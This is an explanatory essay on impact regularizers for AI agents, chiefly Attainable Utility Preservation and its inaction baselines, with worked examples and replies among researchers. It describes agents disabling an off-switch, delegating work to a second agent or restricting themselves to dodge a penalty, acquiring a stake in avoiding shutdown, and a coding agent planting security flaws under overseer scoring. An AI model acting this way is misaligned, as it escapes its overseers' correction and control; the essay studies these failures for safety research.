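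The Q-values also limited how far ahead the agent looked. With the SafeLife discount factor of 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 5% of an immediate one, yet the AUP agent's episodes on append-still averaged about 780 steps. In a note he added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* in 2021, Turner said he expected AUP to have more trouble with effects far from the agent, which may not affect its auxiliary values.

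SafeLife is weak evidence for the stepwise baseline in particular, because Turner and colleagues tried no other baseline with the AUP penalty. The closest comparison was an agent called Naive, which lost reward for every cell that differed from the start of the episode. On the three tasks without random new cells, Naive kept side effects low but earned less than AUP. On append-spawn, which has them, it wandered about and usually earned nothing. One would expect this from a starting state baseline in a world that changes by itself. But Naive also used a different deviation measure, which counted moving a crate aside the same as wedging it into a corner, so the baseline may not be the cause.

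The auxiliary goal also mattered. When a random projection of the screen replaced the trained network, AUP reduced side effects only slightly on three tasks but still cut them by 48% on append-spawn.

Turner and colleagues measured side effects against the initial inaction baseline, comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those in a world that had evolved naturally for the same time. An agent that disturbed a pattern and then restored it could get a perfect score, even though the AUP penalty used in training, which has a different baseline, would have counted both changes.

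### Later formulas that keep the comparison

In another post from February 2020, Turner considered how a far more capable agent might get around the penalty. It might build a machine that holds it back whenever it pursues the auxiliary goal. It could then gain as much power as it liked without changing the measured value. He therefore replaced the auxiliary goal with the agent's own task. The new penalty counts only increases in how well the agent could do its task from the next step on, compared with one no-op. It divides the increase by what the agent would lose by waiting for that step.

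This division was meant to keep the penalty from vanishing when shutdown is still some way off. Suppose the best action would leave the task's attainable utility at 100, and a no-op would leave it at 99.6. The increase is 0.4 and the loss from waiting is also about 0.4, so their ratio is about 1 and the penalty is about $\lambda$, however small the increase and the loss are. On Correction, the new agent disabled the switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the old one-step agent.

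The result is less reassuring than it looks, because any action that is best for the task and earns no immediate reward has a penalty of about $\lambda$, whether it disables a switch or just moves the agent a square closer to its goal. Turner traced the penalty to the agent's efficient progress towards the goal. The agent spares the switch because the whole trip is heavily penalized, and it would be just as reluctant on a level of the same length with no switch. The new penalty also doesn't count breaking a vase if the task doesn't need the vase.

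*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of AUP as one of five objectives for an agent that should accept correction and shutdown. The agent has only a belief about the state of the world. The penalty is the average change in the expected values of several auxiliary functions from its belief before an action to its belief afterwards. The functions score the state itself, without rollouts and without assuming that the agent will go on to pursue them. One function can record whether the off-switch works, so that disabling the switch immediately changes its score from 1 to 0. The penalty then covers this delayed effect without look-ahead, provided the designer has thought of it beforehand.

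Nayebi describes the reference point as inaction, but defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is. The comparison is therefore with the moment before the action, which could bring back the incentive to interfere in a world that changes on its own. Elsewhere in the paper, Nayebi uses an ordinary stepwise comparison, in which no move may increase the expected loss of human control beyond what it would be after a no-op at that step.

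Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a designated baseline action. The system raises $\lambda$ after a harmful choice and lowers it after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm approaches a target the user sets.

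In the main experiment, an AI coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. When writing the most thorough patch, the agent had a 50% chance of being told to plant a security flaw. The baseline was the patch written with the least effort. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29% of the problems but let through a sabotaged patch in 55% of cases. Always choosing the baseline solved 12% and let none through. With a target of 10% for sabotaged patches, the system let one through in 9.7% of cases and solved 15.3% of the problems.

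These overseers score a patch without a rollout, so a late effect enters the penalty only if an overseer foresees it. The system can still learn from harm discovered later. If every harm is known within $D$ steps, the delay adds at most $D/(t+1)$ to the guaranteed bound on average harm after step $t$, and this addition shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows.

The guarantee depends on the baseline action never doing harm, because at a high enough $\lambda$ the system always chooses it. For a set of text adventure games with no option to do nothing, Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. They acknowledge that a suitable baseline is hard to specify or learn in some domains.

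## When doing nothing is the wrong thing to compare with

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to put a rescued vase back in danger, but it also removes the agent's reason to undo effects it should undo. In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and several co-authors therefore recommended the initial inaction baseline instead.

### The door and the red light

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of an agent that has to go to the shop. It must open the front door to get out, and it should close the door behind it, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

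Suppose reaching the shop earns a reward of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The only auxiliary goal has a value of 1 if the vase survives and 0 if it doesn't, which the agent measures with a rollout to the end of the episode. The vase breaks if the agent opens the door and then waits, but survives if the agent stays at home and waits, so opening the door incurs a penalty of 0.3. Once the door is open, closing it saves the vase, while waiting lets it break, so closing the door incurs another penalty of 0.3. Walking on incurs no penalty, because the vase breaks whether the agent walks or waits.

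If the episode runs for ten more steps after the door opens, the totals are:

| What the agent does | Total under initial inaction | Total under stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | −2.3 | 0.7 |
| Opens the door and closes it behind itself | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |

These are the same totals as for the vase on the conveyor belt, where the designers wanted the agent to leave its change in place. Here they want it to reverse the change. The penalty depends only on the size of each change in the auxiliary value, which is 1 every time, so it can't favour reversal in one case and discourage it in the other. Adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't help, because closing the door always adds a second penalty.

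If the penalty counted only losses, the agent could close the door without being penalized. It would then score 0.7 whether or not it closed the door, and it would probably still leave the door open because closing it slightly delays the reward. Dropping the rollout makes things worse, because the vase would then break without any penalty.

Krakovna's other example is a car on a straight road. The agent earns its reward at the far end, so it accelerates, and the car then keeps moving if the agent does nothing. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The rollout penalises the agent for the accident when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, braking adds to the penalty, but hitting the pedestrian doesn't. Giving the pedestrian's life more weight in the auxiliary goals would also raise the penalty for braking. The initial inaction baseline compares the agent's situation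 with one in which the car never moved, so the agent has a reason to stop at the light.

### Changing the reward or resetting the baseline

An agent with the initial inaction baseline closes the door, but it also puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna proposes preventing this by giving the task reward in every state where the task remains done. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step the vase is off the belt, over eleven steps. Keeping the vase safe scores 11 × (1 − 0.3) = 7.7, while putting it back after the first step scores 0.7.

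The 2020 paper's experiments don't test this, because none of the levels had a delayed effect for the agent to undo. The agent earned extra reward for staying able to complete future tasks that it could also have completed after doing nothing from the start. On the two smallest kinds of level and two harder box-pushing puzzles, the exact version of this method avoided both interference and side effects wherever the researchers could run it.

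Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give three reasons to doubt the remedy. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore harm that follows from the finished task. Some tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward bit by bit. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the vase example, the agent would lose 7 if it were shut down right after the rescue.

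Krakovna also proposed restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the comparison would start from a world where the vase is safe, so the agent would have no reason to put it back. Opening the front door earns no task reward, so the door would still be closed in the baseline, and the agent would have a reason to close it.

This handles both examples, but only if rewards are rare and given for actually completing the task. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. If they gave one for getting out of the house, the baseline would restart with the door already open. The method still needs rollouts whenever the baseline restarts and at the end of the episode, to catch effects that haven't yet appeared.

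Lindner and colleagues prefer to distinguish the two kinds of undoing directly. The open door is a means of reaching the shop, while the unbroken vase is a consequence of completing the task. Given a diagram of what causes what, a designer could let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. But someone has to supply the diagram, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how the approach would work for tasks without a distinct goal.

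In 2021, Daniel Filan raised the door example with Turner on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI risk research. Turner conceded that the stepwise baseline treats the wind's response the same way as a person's. When Filan asked whether a cleaner division would keep the benefits without the problem, Turner answered, "I basically don't know yet".

Filan suggested distinguishing people from things like the wind, or distinguishing means from ends, which Krakovna had proposed to him. Turner thought either might work well enough in practice, but expected both to be messy and exploitable in unusual cases. He also pointed out that rollouts don't fix the baseline here, because the agent is penalized for a broken vase when it opens the door and penalized again for preventing the breakage.

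### When doing nothing crashes the car

A car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy (a rule for choosing actions), and that inaction isn't safe for tasks that need continuous control. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because it starts each comparison from a moving car. The initial inaction baseline usually leaves the car parked, but it has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver halfway through a journey.

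Krakovna and colleagues describe the problem on a winding road, where the agent has to keep steering to stay on it. Suppose the agent gets a penalty of 0.3 for steering round each bend, because doing nothing would take the car off the road. Four bends then add up to a penalty of 1.2, which is more than the reward of 1 for arriving, so the agent does better by never setting out. If it took over the car with four bends still ahead, it would score −0.2 for driving on and 0 for letting the car crash.

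Krakovna's group doesn't think a baseline has to be safe. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, they say it should represent what happens by default, and that bad outcomes of doing nothing don't count as side effects of the agent's actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly says that this literature uses a no-op baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. This makes sense for a robot that nobody switched on, but less sense for a driver, who is responsible for what happens when they let go of the wheel.

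Turner replies in a footnote to *Attainable Utility Preservation* that the problem is the inaction policy, not the stepwise comparison. That seems right but incomplete. The agent could compare each action with any default policy, and if the default were to follow the road, ordinary steering would incur no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues considered this default but found it hard to say what the equivalent would be in general.

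Some environments have no null action. Turner's example on AXRP is an agent that moves down a branching tree and must choose a branch at every step, losing access to all the others. Nayebi stipulates that inaction leaves the world as it is, but a driver has no action that does this, because the traffic keeps moving.

Turner has considered several substitutes:

- **A "dumber" trained policy.** The agent would compare its actions with those of a simpler agent that already behaves normally. For a car, this means first training a driver that doesn't crash. If the simpler agent also breaks vases, the AUP agent can break the same ones without a penalty.
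- **A policy that maximises power.** Turner uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This default would keep a crate out of a corner, but in the real world it would mean gathering resources, and Turner said he wouldn't use it there.
- **A policy that maintains power.** Filan suggested this as a milder version, and Turner thought it plausible and probably better. Both would fail on the sushi belt, because the default policy itself would stop the sushi from reaching the end. An agent that left the sushi alone would then be the one deviating from the baseline.
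- **A request for inspection.** In 2018 Turner considered a default in which a very capable agent asks its engineers to inspect its plan and then does nothing for a month or two. If they disliked the plan, they would shut it down.

Turner thinks a no-op is useful because it leaves the agent able to pursue whatever goal its designers later give it, and the power-based defaults are meant to capture this property. He expects any impact measure to struggle when an agent must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on the correct goal.

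### What to assume after the action

A rollout also assumes that the agent does nothing after the action it is considering. As Lindner and colleagues put it, the agent can consider jumping but can't plan its landing. Turner saw this effect in 2018 in a gridworld from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where the agent waited until near the end of its plan before crossing a dog's path, because stopping there would have counted as impact. He saw some value in this, since an agent that avoids plans that are dangerous to interrupt does less damage if somebody switches it off halfway.

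Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the simulated agent continue with its current policy instead. In the door example, this would remove the penalty for opening the door if the agent was going to close it. But closing the door would still incur a penalty of 0.3 if doing nothing at that moment would let the vase break. An agent that planned to leave the door open would also incur a penalty of 0.3, when it opened the door. Both plans would therefore have the same total penalty, and the agent would still have no positive reason to close the door.

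Even a harmless default can be a poor comparison in a chaotic world, where a small movement can eventually change the weather. A penalty that counted every such difference would discourage nearly all action, and lowering $\lambda$ to permit the harmless changes would also permit real damage. The problem gets worse as an agent gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances that the agent didn't cause, instead of comparing two exact futures. AUP already does some of this averaging because it uses expected values, but only over what the agent can't predict.

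### Leaving the work to another agent

In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that creates a second agent to do its work. From then on, the first agent does nothing. Its action is the same as the no-op at every step, so the stepwise penalty is zero whatever the second agent does.

Krakovna replied that this is another delayed effect, which rollouts are meant to handle. The second agent keeps acting in the simulated future, so the first agent is penalized, when it creates the second, for any resulting change in the auxiliary values. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that the second agent would be certain to affect, such as one that rewards every state except the one before its creation.

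Armstrong answered that a penalty prevents delegation only if it is large enough to make delegating a worse choice than working normally. The penalty applies only once, and a capable second agent could keep its measured effects small, so delegation might incur a smaller penalty than any useful action the first agent could take itself. He also argued that the rollout measures what the second agent actually does, and may miss abilities that it gains but doesn't use, which are the ones AUP was supposed to limit.

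Krakovna agreed that the size of the penalty matters, and added that delegation in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with initial inaction for the rest of the episode. On a winding road, this would save the agent the repeated penalties for steering. She considered those penalties a general fault of inaction rollouts that still needed fixing, so her reply shows that delegation has a drawback for the agent, but not that it is large enough to deter the agent from delegating.

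### Paying to have fewer options

Armstrong also argued that AUP makes an agent time-inconsistent. By his definition, an agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can choose later. In his post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, he begins with the stepwise baseline and uses it for the worked example, then extends the argument to the other two baselines.

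In the example, a robot earns $r$ for reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary goal, which the robot isn't trying to achieve, gives $p$ for reaching a red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes the red one, so the red goal becomes easier to attain and then harder again. The robot is penalized for both changes. If it could first block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for more than thirty turns, it would be penalized once for the block and could then walk past without further penalties.

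Take $r = 2$, $p = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, with a block of 31 turns and no other scaling of the penalty. Walking straight there scores

$$2\gamma^8 - 2(\gamma^3-\gamma^7) \approx 0.36$$

while blocking itself first scores

$$2\gamma^8 - (\gamma^7-\gamma^{34}) \approx 0.41$$

The robot therefore prefers the block, even though it would never have gone south. It gives up only an option that was used to calculate the penalty.

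The result depends on the discount factor. At the usual gridworld value of 0.996, the robot loses about 0.10 by using the block and only 0.03 by walking directly, so it does better without the block. Armstrong's example shows that AUP can reward an agent for restricting itself, but not that an agent would restrict itself at every discount factor.

This is compatible with the theorem in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that Turner's 2018 formula is dynamically consistent, because the theorem concerns a different formula and a different property. Turner showed that, if the unit of impact stays constant and the agent carries its past penalties forward, it expects to score the rest of a plan the same later as it does now. Armstrong used a version with a single auxiliary goal and asked whether the agent would give up reward to restrict itself. An agent could satisfy Turner's theorem and still do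 this, because it would judge the trade the same way before and after making it.

Turner wanted dynamic consistency to include having no incentive to get around the penalty, but his theorem doesn't prove that. His separate intent verification rule, which isn't in the later formula, might have ruled out blocking the way south, because doing so makes the blue button no easier to reach.

Armstrong later traced the problem to the Q-values and not to the baseline, so switching to another baseline wouldn't remove it from AUP. A Q-value is calculated assuming the agent takes the best available actions, so removing an action can change the penalty. If the penalty depended only on the previous and current states, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would have no such reason to restrict its later choices, even with a stepwise baseline. He added that an agent might still put itself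 in a state where some actions no longer work, which is almost the same as restricting its choices.

### Turner's later view of AUP

In February 2020 Turner put the chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for "an extremely wide class of real-world tasks" at 65%, provided the agents are less capable than humans. His June 2021 note to *Attainable Utility Preservation* warned about distant effects and narrowed the claim. He still expected AUP to solve a significant part of the problem for such agents when one agent serves one person or group, but he expected trouble when an agent has no body and doesn't act on nearby objects. Changing the baseline wouldn't help, because the penalty for breaking a vase on the other side of the world can be close to zero with any baseline.

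Turner was less hopeful about very capable systems. He worried less about them breaking vases than about them taking power from people, and he doubted that a penalty on a goal-maximising agent could cleanly prevent that. Even if designers had a reliable way to set how much impact an agent may have, he said on AXRP, companies would compete by allowing a little more, and he expected somebody to allow too much. A good penalty also wouldn't guarantee that training produced an agent with the intended goal.

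Turner has since added a more basic warning to the copy of the 2020 post on his website. He wrote the post as if reward functions specify goals, which he now calls a misconception. He thinks reward mostly determines how strongly each piece of experience changes the system during training, and that the trained system doesn't necessarily pursue reward.

This changes little for the gridworld agents that planned ahead, because their program searched for the plan with the highest total. Training a network like the SafeLife agent would tend to discourage closing the door, because closing it gives a lower total. The trained agent's behavior at a door it had never seen would depend on what it learned from those rewards.
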